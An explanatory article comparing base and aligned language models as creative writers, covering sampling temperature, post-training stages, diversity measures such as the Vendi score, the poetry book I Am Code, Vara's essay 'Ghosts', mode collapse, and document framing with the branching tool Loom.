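# Base models and aligned models as creative writers

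## Base models, aligned models and how variety in writing is measured

A base model is a large language model that has gone through pretraining only. Pretraining teaches the network to do one task, predicting how a text continues, using trillions of words from web pages, papers and other documents. The resulting model continues whatever text a user gives it. An aligned model is the same network after post-training, which trains it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Chatbots use aligned models, which companies also sell as "instruct" or "chat" models.

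Writers and researchers who have worked with both base and aligned models report that base models write more varied and surprising prose, in more distinct voices. They also report that base models repeat themselves, drift off topic and fail to follow instructions. These reports leave open which part of post-training narrows the writing and how much of the lost variety was worth having. The answers depend on how a model produces text and on what people mean by "variety" and "creative", which are used for several different things.

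### How a model picks the next word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The process then repeats, so a 500-token story takes 500 draws.

In this example, only six words can follow the fragment "The baker opened the". The column for temperature 1 gives made-up probabilities for these words, and the other columns show how two common settings change them.

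| Next word | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 1, top-p 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oven | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| door | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| shop | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| letter | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| window | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| grave | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0 |

Temperature, written T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

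$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower values favour tokens that were already likely, and higher values flatten the distribution. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt gives the same text every time. When Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) generated Czech text at temperature 0 for *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, some models repeated one sentence or paragraph indefinitely.

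Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, cuts off the unlikely end of the list. The program keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest and rescales the probabilities that remain. With p at 0.95, it keeps the first five words in the table, which add up to 0.96, and discards "grave". A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens in that tail, most of them wrong in context, and one bad draw can lead to degeneration (loops, nonsense or empty repetition). *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) explains that a higher temperature usually increases diversity but lowers quality, and that users add a cutoff such as top-p to limit the damage. The cutoff can also remove interesting choices, such as "The baker opened the grave", the only continuation in the table that a reader might remember.

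### "Write a story about a baker"

An aligned model given the line "Write a story about a baker" writes a story, perhaps one that begins with a village and the smell of bread at four in the morning.

For a base model, the same line is the start of an unknown document, and the most likely continuation depends on where such lines usually occur. They are common in lists of writing exercises, so the model may well continue with "Write a story about a lost dog" and "Write a story about two sisters who share a secret" instead of writing about a baker. A homework forum thread or a teacher's marking scheme would be just as plausible a continuation.

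The standard real example comes from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT, an aligned version of the base model GPT-3. The prompt was a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. In the published sample, GPT-3 responded with four similar requests, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT's answer began "People went to the moon". Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios that GPT-3 continues a prompt as if it were text on a random webpage (*An AI to follow instructions*, 2022).

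To get a story from a base model, a writer has to supply the beginning of a document in which a story would naturally come next, a technique called document framing. A title page, an author's name and a first sentence about the baker usually work better than any instruction.

Aligned models have the opposite problem. Milička and colleagues gave base and aligned models the first 500 words of existing texts to continue. The base models did so, but the aligned models tended to treat the passage as a problem to solve. They answered questions in it, summarized it or rated it until the researchers added an explicit instruction to continue in the same manner and style.

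### From base model to aligned model

Most open recipes now run post-training in the same order: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then preference optimization, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an openly released model family from the Allen Institute for AI, follows it, and so does the institute's next family, which Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe. The institute publishes the Olmo 3 data and a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) from every stage, so researchers can see what each stage does. The amounts below are for the 7-billion-parameter "Think" version, which generates a stretch of reasoning before its answer. The post-training figures come from Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

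| Stage | Training material | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web text, academic PDFs and other documents | up to 5.9 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | Code, mathematics and question answering, with some instruction examples | 100 billion tokens |
| Long-context extension | Long documents | 50 billion tokens |
| SFT | Prompts with example answers from two other models | about 2.3 million examples |
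| DPO | Pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected | about 200,000 pairs |
| RLVR | Prompts with a reward for each answer | about 105,000 prompts |

The stages in the first three rows produce the base model. In midtraining, Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces to prepare the model for the later stages, so the base model is not purely a product of the web. A base model from 2025 has therefore trained on requests with answers attached, and it may respond to the baker line with a story where GPT-3 would have produced a list.

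SFT still trains the model to predict the next token, but on example answers to instructions, so the model learns to imitate those answers. Preference optimization instead trains the model on comparisons between answers. The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, reports that the company started with a few tens of thousands of human-written responses. Human labelers then ranked several outputs for the same prompt. OpenAI fitted a reward model to predict which output they would prefer, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model toward outputs with high predicted reward. The newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains directly on the preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. RLVR comes last and rewards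 results that a program can check, such as a correct sum or code that passes its tests. Olmo 3's version of this stage also covers general chat, where no such check exists. A short story has no correct answer either, so training with only checkable rewards would provide no direct signal for fiction.

Post-training takes far less compute and data than pretraining. For InstructGPT, OpenAI reported that it took under 2% as much of each, yet labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI's explanation for this large change in behaviour was that post-training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had.

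The standard versions of these stages do not reward variety. A rater who compares two stories about a baker picks the better one, regardless of whether the model writes that story once in fifty attempts or every time. Any effect on variety is therefore a side effect of the training.

### What "more creative" can mean

Someone who calls base models more creative may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

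Researchers most often test claims about variety across samples, for example by asking a model for a story about a baker fifty times and measuring how much the stories differ. Peeperkorn and colleagues point out that diversity is a property of a set, so a single text cannot be diverse, however odd it is.

Surprise within a text is a separate measure, and it can be calculated from a single text. If a word had probability p, its surprise in bits is the base-2 logarithm of 1/p. In the baker example, "oven" has a surprise of 1.3 bits and "grave" 4.6. The entropy of that step is the average surprise of all six words, weighted by their probabilities. It is 2.2 bits at temperature 1 and 1.5 bits at temperature 0.5. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) track entropy token by token to see where in an answer the model's options narrow. High entropy doesn't guarantee good writing,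 since a random string of words also has high entropy.

Another kind of variety is range of voice, meaning whether a model can sound like a memoir, a mystery or a newspaper as required. Milička and colleagues, linguists at Charles University in Prague, measured this with a method from corpus linguistics that counts 67 grammatical and lexical features of a text and places the text on six scales, one of which runs from narrative to non-narrative. They compared each model's continuation of a British English text with the author's own continuation. The base version of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 came closest overall, differing from the original on average by about as much as the first and second halves of the human texts differed from each other. davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, also did well. The aligned version of Llama 3.1 broke down on part of the sample, and those continuations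 landed at nearly the same point on some of the scales, whatever the source text. The result was quite different in Czech, where the researchers had no properly working base model because the candidates repeated fragments or reverted to English. The method measures how closely a model matches a voice supplied by the prompt, not whether it would arrive at an interesting voice without one.

Finally, there is originality as readers judge it, which has no formula. It depends on what the readers have read before and on how many of the model's texts they see. If fifty readers each received the same baker story, they could all find it fresh even though the model had zero variety across samples. Asking readers to judge the whole set would solve that, but Peeperkorn and colleagues note that this takes extensive reading and tires people out, which is one reason they and most others in this field rely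 on automatic measures.

### Measuring variety across samples

Lexical diversity concerns the words on the page. The simplest version takes all the n-grams in a set of texts (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) and divides the number of distinct ones by the total. Length distorts this ratio, because longer texts repeat common phrases by chance. Karouzos and colleagues use a corrected form, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams, which divides the number of distinct n-grams U by the number that T random draws from a vocabulary of size V would give:

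$$\text{EAD} = \frac{U}{V\left(1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right)}$$

Embedding distance measures how much texts differ in meaning. A second, smaller model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content near each other. For every pair of texts from the same prompt, the researcher takes one minus the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, then averages over the pairs. An average of 0 means the embeddings all point the same way, and an average near 1 means the texts have little in common. Studies use different embedding models, so a distance of 0.3 in one study may not mean the same as 0.3 in another.

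Post-training can make a model's wording more varied while making its stories more alike. On story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that lexical diversity rose from 0.23 in the Olmo 3 base model to 0.80 in the finished Think model, while average embedding distance, which measures how much the stories differ in meaning, fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Loops in the base model's output may account for some of its low lexical score, since repeating a phrase adds text but no new wording. With lexical diversity as the only measure, post-training would have appeared to increase variety.

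The measure that recurs most in this literature is the Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted from ecology. Ecologists describe a habitat by its effective number of species: ten equally common species count as ten, while a habitat where one species has nearly taken over counts as little more than one. The Vendi score gives the effective number of different texts in a set. The researcher chooses a similarity function that gives 1 for a text compared with itself and 0 for two texts with nothing in common, and fills an N-by-N matrix K with the similarities of all pairs among N texts. Dividing K by N gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ are never negative and sum to one, so they behave like the shares of species in a population. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

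$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

Suppose there are four baker stories, and they form two identical pairs with nothing in common between the pairs. The matrix K then has two blocks of ones and zeros elsewhere:

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of K/4 are ½, ½, 0 and 0. Their entropy is log 2, and the exponential of that is a score of 2, so the set effectively contains two different stories. If all four stories are wholly dissimilar, K has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, every eigenvalue of K/4 is ¼, the entropy is log 4 and the score is 4. Four copies of one story score 1. The score for any set of N stories lies between 1 and N, and *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), a survey of such measures, gives the same range.

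Working the same four-story example through a few more cases shows where the Vendi score and the average distance part ways.

| Four stories | Average distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 1 |
| Three identical, one unrelated | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| Two identical pairs | 0.67 | 2 |
| Every pair half alike | 0.50 | 2.93 |
| All unrelated | 1 | 4 |

A set of three identical stories and one unrelated story has the same average distance as a set of four stories in which every pair overlaps by half. Most editors would much prefer the second set, and the Vendi score distinguishes the two. Friedman and Dieng add that average distance becomes less sensitive as the number of distinct groups rises, whereas the Vendi score doubles when the number of equally common, unrelated groups doubles.

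When applied to fiction, the score misses any resemblance between stories that its similarity function misses. N-gram counts capture wording and embeddings capture content, but neither is likely to register that fifty different plots all end with the same kind of reconciliation. The score also depends on the number of samples, N, so scores from 16 and 50 samples are not directly comparable. It does not measure quality, so four unrelated pages of gibberish could score close to 4. Friedman and Dieng therefore advise using it alongside a quality measure.

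Some researchers compare a model's stories with human ones. Recall is the share of human stories that fall inside the region of embedding space that the model's stories cover, and precision is the share of the model's stories that fall inside the human region. A model that produces one competent story over and over has high precision and low recall. MAUVE, another common score, compares the two distributions as a whole. Peeperkorn and colleagues caution that a low MAUVE score can come from poor writing or from sameness, with no way to tell which. All three measures need large samples and a good collection of human stories.

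### The prompt gets in the way

It is hard to compare a base model and an aligned model fairly because the same prompt may not work for both. The aligned model can follow the baker line as an instruction, but the base model may respond with a list of exercises, and the researcher is then comparing stories with lists. If each model gets the kind of prompt it needs, the prompts may cause part of any difference in the results.

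The chat template reduces the variety of aligned models' writing by enough to worry about. This template is a set of special markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins, and aligned models normally receive their instructions inside it. Yun and colleagues gave five aligned models the same instructions with and without the template. On all three story-completion tasks, every model's results were more varied without it, as measured by embedding distance. For the aligned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, removing the template raised the distance from 0.33 to 0.42 on story prompts collected from Reddit, and from 0.19 to 0.38 on a set of very short everyday stories. The other six tasks, which included news and travel writing, followed the same pattern with four exceptions among thirty results. Replacing the markers with meaningless ones recovered little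 of the variety, and even plain labels for "user" and "assistant" kept it low.

A study that tests a base model on bare text and an aligned model inside its template will find a gap in variety, and some of that gap would disappear if the researcher removed the template. The template's markers narrow the output because post-training put them around its examples, so this part of the gap is also a product of training. A novelist who works in a chat window faces the whole gap because the template is always present, while someone with direct access to the weights can avoid part of it by leaving the template out.

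Peeperkorn and colleagues designed their experiment around this problem. They took 53 prompts from the Reddit collection and generated 50 stories per prompt under three conditions: a base model with a completion prompt, its aligned version with the same completion prompt, and the aligned version with its chat template. The completion prompt consisted of the premise, a line introducing the story, and the first 20 tokens of a human-written story. Across five model families, the aligned models were less diverse than their base models even with the same prompt, and the chat template usually lowered diversity further. This is good evidence that both the prompt and the weights contribute to the gap.

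The human openings were included because base models without them often produced repetitive text or things that were not stories. But each of the 50 samples started from a different opening, so some of the variety in every condition came from the Reddit writers. The design cannot show how varied a base model's stories would be if it had to write its own first sentence.

Sampling settings raise a similar difficulty. Karouzos and colleagues ran every Olmo 3 model at temperature 0.6, although the recommended value for the base model is 1.0. Using the same temperature for every model removes one possible cause of differences between them. But a lower temperature concentrates probability on the most likely words, so the base model probably produced less varied text than a writer would get from it at the recommended setting.

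## I Am Code and other early writing with GPT-3 models

*I Am Code* (2023) is a book of poems by code-davinci-002, a base model that OpenAI built for writing computer code. Its editors, the journalist Brent Katz, the farmer Josh Morgenthau and the humorist Simon Rich, came to believe that ChatGPT, the aligned model most people used first, was a far duller writer. West and Potts (2025) used that claim as the starting point for a controlled test in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*. The novelist Vauhini Vara and a pseudonymous researcher called janus, who also worked with GPT-3 models in those years, reported similar differences.

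### How the editors got the poems

Dan Selsam, a childhood friend of Rich who worked at OpenAI, showed the group the model at Morgenthau's wedding in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out. Somebody suggested a poem in the style of Philip Larkin, and the model wrote one within a second. In This American Life's *That Other Guy* (episode 832, 2024), the reporter David Kestenbaum says that they searched for the poem online and found that Larkin had not written it.

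The editors soon got bored with imitations and asked for poems in the model's own voice. They gave it some of its own imitations of great poets, then told it to continue as itself and write about its hardships, its joys and "above all, its ambivalence about the human world". Another prompt introduced a cheerful, upbeat poem by code-davinci-002 about its feelings toward humans. This is document framing, in which the prompt reads like part of an anthology. It also means that the editors had outlined the poet's character before the model wrote anything.

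The editors almost always used a temperature of 0.7 and a maximum length of 256 tokens, according to Hachette Book Group's author page for *code-davinci-002*. That temperature is below 1, so the strangeness of the poems did not come from turning up the randomness.

The editors also gave the model feedback. In *The tortured ‘I’ in AI*, an extract from the book published in Daily Maverick, Morgenthau explains that they told it what they liked and encouraged themes that intrigued them. Later they only told it which poems they liked best and asked for more like them. The feedback didn't change the model's weights and had an effect only while it was in the prompt, but each choice influenced the next batch. Morgenthau concedes that if they had fed back the most cheerful poems instead, they might have ended up with a different book.

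Reports differ on how many poems there were. In The Daily Beast's *This Book of AI Poetry Should Scare the Hell Out of You*, Morgenthau said the three editors read over 20,000. *First ever AI-written poetry anthology is bleak and alarming*, a 2023 New York Post report, put the total at over 10,000, with fewer than 100 in print. On either count, fewer than 1% of the poems were published. The editors printed those poems without changes, including typos. They estimated that about nine in ten of the early pieces were boring, repetitive or plagiarized.

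### What the poems are like

When This American Life asked Rich for a poem to end on, he chose "I Am a Sesamoid Bone" because he finds it beautiful. The speaker prays, "Please do not sell me on eBay", then becomes a sweet potato, a jackdaw that steals a coin and a bone "fit only for kissing". The poem doesn't rhyme, and no theme or explanation connects the prayer, the online auction and the images of food, anatomy and birds. In a shorter poem, a scientist asks the speaker who it is, and it answers that it is a dog in front of its master. She throws a stick, and the poem ends with the speaker fetching it.

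ChatGPT's poems about itself were much more predictable. The one Kestenbaum read on the programme rhymes "a dance in the code" with "the digital abode". Morgenthau's sample rhymes "creation" with "imagination" and reassures the reader that the machine is there to serve.

Many of the other poems in *I Am Code* are about a menacing or lonely machine. The critic at Kirkus Reviews thought they sounded exactly like what people have imagined robots feeling since Philip K. Dick and Isaac Asimov. Rich agrees that science fiction in the training data is the most likely source. The poet Sharon Olds, one of the few poets who agreed to judge the work, said she would put the model on the waiting list for New York University's writing programme.

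Repetition also makes the poems hard to interpret. One poem that disturbed Morgenthau has the line "my creator is dead" nine times in a row, followed by "HELP ME" eight times. The cheerful poem about humans turned into a claim to be God, repeated indefinitely. Base models often fall into loops on any subject, so repetition that reads as anguish may just be a failure of text generation.

Joey Connolly's hostile essay in PN Review (2024) calls *I Am Code* boring and objects that its supposed author has no consistent view of itself, since it has feelings in one poem and cannot feel in another. He is right about the inconsistency, but a base model has no single character to keep consistent. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) describes early models as having incoherent personalities, which is a problem for conversation but useful for sampling literature from many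 perspectives. Connolly also argues that a language model must produce the least surprising poetry possible because it averages its training text. That doesn't follow, because each poem is a series of random draws, which can land far from the average.

### The comparison with ChatGPT

Rich told The Daily Beast that ChatGPT "sucks on purpose" because OpenAI had spent a lot of time and money making it predictable and non-threatening. Morgenthau said the two models came from the same GPT-3 model but were trained differently.

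On the radio, Kestenbaum asked ChatGPT for headlines in the style of the satirical newspaper *The Onion* and read out one about a cat declaring martial law in a living room. Rich didn't find it funny at all. He had already read some headlines by code-davinci-002, including one about a Batman film going over budget because the "director insists on using real Batman". He rated these below professional standard but better than most people could write.

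Rich disliked the chatbots that the public could use, not newer models in general. Selsam later sent him headlines from a newer model that OpenAI had not released, such as "Girlfriend loves you for who you pretended to be", and Rich thought some of them were good enough for *The Onion*.

The comparison was uneven, though. ChatGPT wrote its headline during the interview, while Rich had saved his examples from earlier sessions. For the poems, code-davinci-002 often had examples and a list of themes, whereas Morgenthau's example for ChatGPT was just a request for an "original poem about humans". ChatGPT also used a chat template, which Yun and colleagues found lowers variety by itself.

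Heavy selection favours a model with a wide spread of quality, even if its typical poem is worse. Suppose a reader scores poems from two models and both sets of scores follow a bell curve. The base model's scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 2, and the aligned model's average 5 with a standard deviation of 1. These numbers are made up. If an editor keeps only the best fraction α of the poems, the average score of the ones that remain is

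$$\mu + \sigma\,\frac{\varphi(z_\alpha)}{\alpha}$$

where μ is the model's average, σ its standard deviation, z the cutoff that a fraction α of a standard bell curve exceeds, and φ(z) the height of the curve at that cutoff.

| Poems the editor keeps | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Best 1 in 10 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| Best 1 in 20 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Best 1 in 100 | 8.3 | 7.7 |
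| Best 1 in 200 | 8.8 | 7.9 |

With these numbers, someone who asks each model for one poem gets the better one from the aligned model about four times in five, but an editor who prints only the best one in a hundred gets a better book from the base model. *I Am Code* is therefore decent evidence that code-davinci-002 could produce striking poems, but weak evidence of its usual standard. A poet willing to read 20,000 poems may care only about the best ones, but most users won't read that many.

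The claim soon became difficult to check on the original model because OpenAI restricted code-davinci-002 in March 2023 to people it approved case by case. The editors lost their access.

### Vara's "Ghosts"

Vauhini Vara, a novelist and technology journalist, used GPT-3 to write "Ghosts", an essay about her sister's death that *The Believer* published in 2021. She would write a passage and have GPT-3 continue it, then delete its text, add more of her own and try again. RealClearInvestigations' *Confessions of a Viral AI Writer* (2023), an excerpt from an essay she later wrote for *Wired*, describes the early failures. In one continuation, she became a runner raising money for a cancer organization. On the fourth or fifth attempt, the language about grief began to feel truer to her. Some of that improvement came from her own writing, because the model by then had much more of her account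 to continue.

Vara thinks GPT-3 wrote the best lines in the essay. The passage in Longreads' *Confessions of a Viral AI Writer* (2023) describes the sisters driving home from the beach where the sister who was dying wanted her ashes spread. At a red light, the dying sister takes the narrator's hand, "the hand I write with, the hand I am writing this with." Vara had been trying to connect the person she was before her sister's death with the person left behind, and the hand belonged to both.

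Vara's sister never held her hand at a stoplight, as GPT-3 had written. Vara told Counter Craft's *Processing* (2025) that this made the sentence insufficient for her as a writer, however good it was, and that the model's falsehoods pushed her to write something truer. The essay was first published with an ending by GPT-3, which she later replaced with her own lines. The Third Eye's *The Intractable Courtship Between AI Language Models and Writers* reports her conclusion that the point, for her, was that GPT-3 "couldn't satisfy me as a writer".

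In the Counter Craft interview, she called GPT-3's prose "quote unquote more creative" and more original than ChatGPT's, and concluded that it must be possible to build a model that writes more interestingly. She had used GPT-3 at length on one very personal subject, and ChatGPT differs from it in training data and interface as well as post-training, so her experience can't show which of these explains the difference. It does suggest one reason a novelist might miss the older model. The sentence she admired was an invented memory, and companies train chatbots not to make things up.

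### A model that narrowed without RLHF

janus's evidence concerns text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), which janus wrote while working at that AI safety company, reports that its answers were much more concentrated than those of davinci, the original GPT-3 base model. Some of the experiments asked for random numbers. A model that has learned to give a single best answer tends to have a favourite number, although any number in the range would do. This is mode collapse, the concentration of a model's outputs on a few recurring answers.

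The post also describes another model, which OpenAI had trained to produce text with positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, the plot of its continuation ended up at a wedding party, apparently because weddings scored highest.

janus's original title blamed RLHF. Several credible sources then told janus that text-davinci-002 had not gone through RLHF, and *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* passed on the correction. OpenAI had used a related method with the same human feedback data. Its later documentation called the method FeedME: supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. Neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning was involved, yet the outputs still narrowed.

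This does not rule out human preferences as a cause. Suppose a model writes fifty stories about a baker and labelers give top marks to six, all with warm endings. Fine-tuning on those six teaches the model to write warm endings, and the other 44 stories contribute nothing. The *I Am Code* editors did something similar when they fed their favourite poems back into the prompt, but they could undo it by starting a new prompt, whereas OpenAI trained its labelers' choices into the model's weights.

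For many requests, users want the same answer each time. If a model gives a statement an 80 percent chance of being true, it should always answer "probably", rather than "yes" in four conversations out of five and "no" in the fifth. Someone asking for a poem has no such reason to want the same poem every time.

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* later reported early experiments in which mode collapse was stronger in text-davinci-002 than in the RLHF model, and some RLHF models had higher entropy than base models. A reply disputed the conclusion, arguing that anyone who generated more than a few poems noticed that ChatGPT and text-davinci-003, which did go through RLHF, would not produce kinds of poem that text-davinci-002 and davinci wrote easily. ChatGPT would even keep rhyming while stating that it had stopped. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who has written widely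 about GPT-3 poetry, also treats the compulsive rhyming as mode collapse.

Both findings could be right, because they concern different kinds of variety. A model can have high entropy at each word and still write only rhyming quatrains. The cause is also hard to work out from OpenAI's models. OpenAI's documentation listed text-davinci-002 as a fine-tuned version of code-davinci-002, so comparing it with davinci mixes the effect of fine-tuning with the effect of changing the base model.

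Fine-tuning can also narrow a model towards the kind of writing a poet wants. Lillian-Yvonne Bertram fine-tuned GPT-3 on 225,000 words of Gwendolyn Brooks's books and interviews, much of which Bertram and two graduate students had to scan or type. The reviewer for Reason (2024), also a poet, preferred the resulting model, Warpland 2.0, to plain GPT-3.

### Writers who prefer aligned models

In *Creative writing with AI* (2025), Kaj Sotala explains why he enjoys writing fiction with Claude Opus 4, an aligned model from Anthropic. He used to run out of ideas after a few scenes, and human co-writers were hard to find and keep. With Claude, he discusses the characters over several messages, asks for a scene, discusses it, and then asks for the next. Sometimes he gets three versions of a scene and combines the best parts with his own writing. A base model is poorly suited to this kind of work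 because the writer would have to construct a suitable document to prompt each conversation about a character's motives.

Sotala agrees that the default output can be terrible. When he asked for a breakfast scene with a teenage maths genius, Claude wrote about a boy who calculates the best angle for cutting his eggs and chews exactly sixteen times. When he instead asked for a teenager who has been learning differential equations and is eager to explain them to his father, the boy used a napkin to draw a cooling curve for a cup of coffee. Sotala found this characterization much better. He thinks the model can write almost any kind of fiction but defaults to what an average reader might like when the user gives it little guidance.

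If Sotala is right, post-training has changed the model's defaults more than its abilities. His examples only partly support this. The second scene is better, but both have a boy called Marcus and a kitchen that smells of coffee and burnt toast. The first request may still have been in the conversation, which would explain some of the overlap. Sotala also points out that Claude keeps giving women the surname Chen.

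Other writers have also praised aligned models. Justis Mills, who gave Sotala feedback on the essay, published "AI Can't Write Good Fiction" after trying DeepSeek's model and "Okay, AI Can Write Pretty Good Fiction Now" after trying Claude Opus 4. Mark Marino, who wrote a book with ChatGPT, said in Electronic Book Review's *Hallucinate This!* that ChatGPT "couldn't be a better collaborator", although the interview is playful and ChatGPT takes part in it. In March 2025 a journalist responded to an OpenAI model's story about grief with TechRadar's *ChatGPT just wrote the most beautiful short story*, and ended the headline by wondering what they were even doing here. The story's narrator, an AI, recalls how fine-tuning "shaved off the spiky bits".

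Switching from one aligned model to another changed Mills's mind, so post-training doesn't make every model write the same dull prose. In *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, Gwern objects to judging language models by their chatbot versions at all, because companies have deliberately trained those to be boring. Sotala could not have tested that objection on Claude Opus 4, since Anthropic offers only the aligned version.

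## Loom: writing fiction with a base model by framing and branching

A writer who wants fiction from a base model controls the text it continues, through document framing, and the choice of which continuations to keep. Loom, a writing tool from the early GPT-3 period, helps with that choice. Its branching interface shows several continuations at each point and saves them all as a tree.

### Building a frame

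The first decision is what kind of document the story would appear in. A literary story could come from a magazine, an anthology, a student's portfolio or a fan-fiction site, and each has its own usual style and standard. The writer then types the parts of that document that come before the story: the title, the byline, the date, some surrounding matter and the opening lines. This frame, for an imaginary magazine, would suit a realistic story about a baker:

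> THE HUMBER QUARTERLY
>
> Number 44, Winter 1998
>
> In this issue
>
> Four poems, by Alan Strake (p. 5)
>
> The Ferry Accounts, a story by Jean Oduya (p. 9)
>
> Second Oven, a story by Ruth Pellow (p. 19)
>
> Reviews (p. 31)
>
> **Second Oven**
>
> by Ruth Pellow
>
> *Ruth Pellow ran a bakery in Hull for nineteen years. This is her first published story.*
>
> The baker opened the letter with the bread knife, since that was what he had in his hand, and read it standing up. The council wanted the second oven out by Friday. He read it again, in case it was a different Friday.

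The contents list shows that the magazine prints poems and stories, and its page numbers leave room for a story of about twelve pages. The date makes smartphones unlikely. The note about the author suggests plain prose and some working knowledge of bread. The opening lines probably matter most, because they are a direct example of the writing that should follow, in the past tense and third person, with a dry tone. They also settle the choice of "letter", which in the earlier sampling example had a 10% chance of following "The baker opened the", against 40% for "oven".

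A frame works by changing the odds on what kind of document the text belongs to. If d is a type of document and f is the frame, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(d\mid f)=\frac{P(f\mid d)\,P(d)}{\sum_{d'}P(f\mid d')\,P(d')}$$

Suppose the bare line "Write a story about a baker" leaves three possibilities, and the writer then adds a story title with a byline under it. With made-up numbers, the odds change like this:

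| Type of document | Before | How often a title and byline come next | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of writing exercises | 0.60 | 1% | 0.08 |
| Homework forum | 0.30 | 2% | 0.08 |
| Literary magazine | 0.10 | 60% | 0.83 |

A base model contains no such table, but training on many kinds of documents teaches it to predict text as if it had calculated one. Two short lines are enough to make the magazine the most likely source by a wide margin.

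The same reasoning suggests what would happen if the writer changed only one part of the frame. The right-hand column gives expectations based on how such publications usually read, not recorded outputs.

| Change to the frame | What becomes more likely |
|---|---|
| The byline reads "Ruth Pellow, aged 9" | Short sentences, a dog, a sudden ending |
| The byline names a famous thriller writer | A threat hidden in the letter, and a body by the second page |
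| The publication is a trade magazine for bakers | An article about council rules and the price of ovens |
| The publication is a parish newsletter | A fond anecdote, then the date of the cake sale |
| The date is 1911 | Longer sentences and more formal speech |

If the frame were a trade magazine, the base model would probably continue the same opening lines as a news feature instead of a story, because such magazines sometimes open their features with a small scene.

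In June 2020, during a week of experiments with the original GPT-3 base model, Gwern found that a byline could lead the model to imitate the named author. When a document began "A new essay by Gwern Branwen", the model continued it with a convincing imitation of Gwern's essays. The names of the essayists Scott Alexander and Paul Graham had the same effect.

When a frame was weak, the model could produce the wrong kind of text. A request to summarize a Harry Potter plot in the style of Ernest Hemingway could return a dozen foul-mouthed reviews of twentieth-century literature. When Gwern wanted literary parodies, GPT-3 would start one, then switch to one-line reviews of famous novels or to fan fiction with a self-indulgent preface. Gwern fixed this by writing the first two or three sentences of a parody. GPT-3 finished it and wrote dozens more, since the document now looked like a collection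 of parodies. Given a heading for classic poems rewritten by an AI, GPT-3 followed it too closely. It wrote the poems, then added an explanation of neural networks and a discussion of why machines can never be creative.

Gwern advises imagining that the prompt arrived in an email from a stranger, with no other context, and asking what it would seem to be. The frame should also contain no mistakes or irrelevant details, because a base model usually continues careless text with more careless text.

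For fiction, Gwern set the temperature as high as 1 and top-p at about 0.95. He usually left off the penalties that discourage repeated words, because he thought fiction needs repetition. OpenAI's interface also had a "best of" option, which generated several completions and returned the one with the highest total probability. This helped with trivia questions but could hurt poetry by making loops and memorized poems more common. With Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", GPT-3 kept returning chunks of the original. The most probable continuation is often the most familiar one, so a writer needs another way to choose among completions.

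### Writing as a tree

janus, who later wrote about mode collapse in text-davinci-002, first used GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game. According to *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, janus spent hundreds of hours with GPT-3 and built Loom after getting direct access to it. No Categories' *Multiverse Writing* quotes the developer's complaint about AI Dungeon. A player could retry a passage as often as they liked, but the game saved only one version of the adventure. Duplicating the adventure before each experiment soon produced a pile of copies with no record of where they had diverged.

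*Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) describes Loom's design. In a session on the baker story, the writer might enter the frame, which becomes the root of the tree, and ask for several continuations. Each one appears as a separate child of the root. In one the baker hides the oven behind a false wall, in another he phones his brother, and in a third the letter turns out to be for the shop next door. The writer picks the one with the brother, cuts the passage off where it gets dull, rewrites a line and generates again from there. If the story stops working three passages later, the writer goes back to the root and tries the false wall, and the brother's branch stays in the tree.

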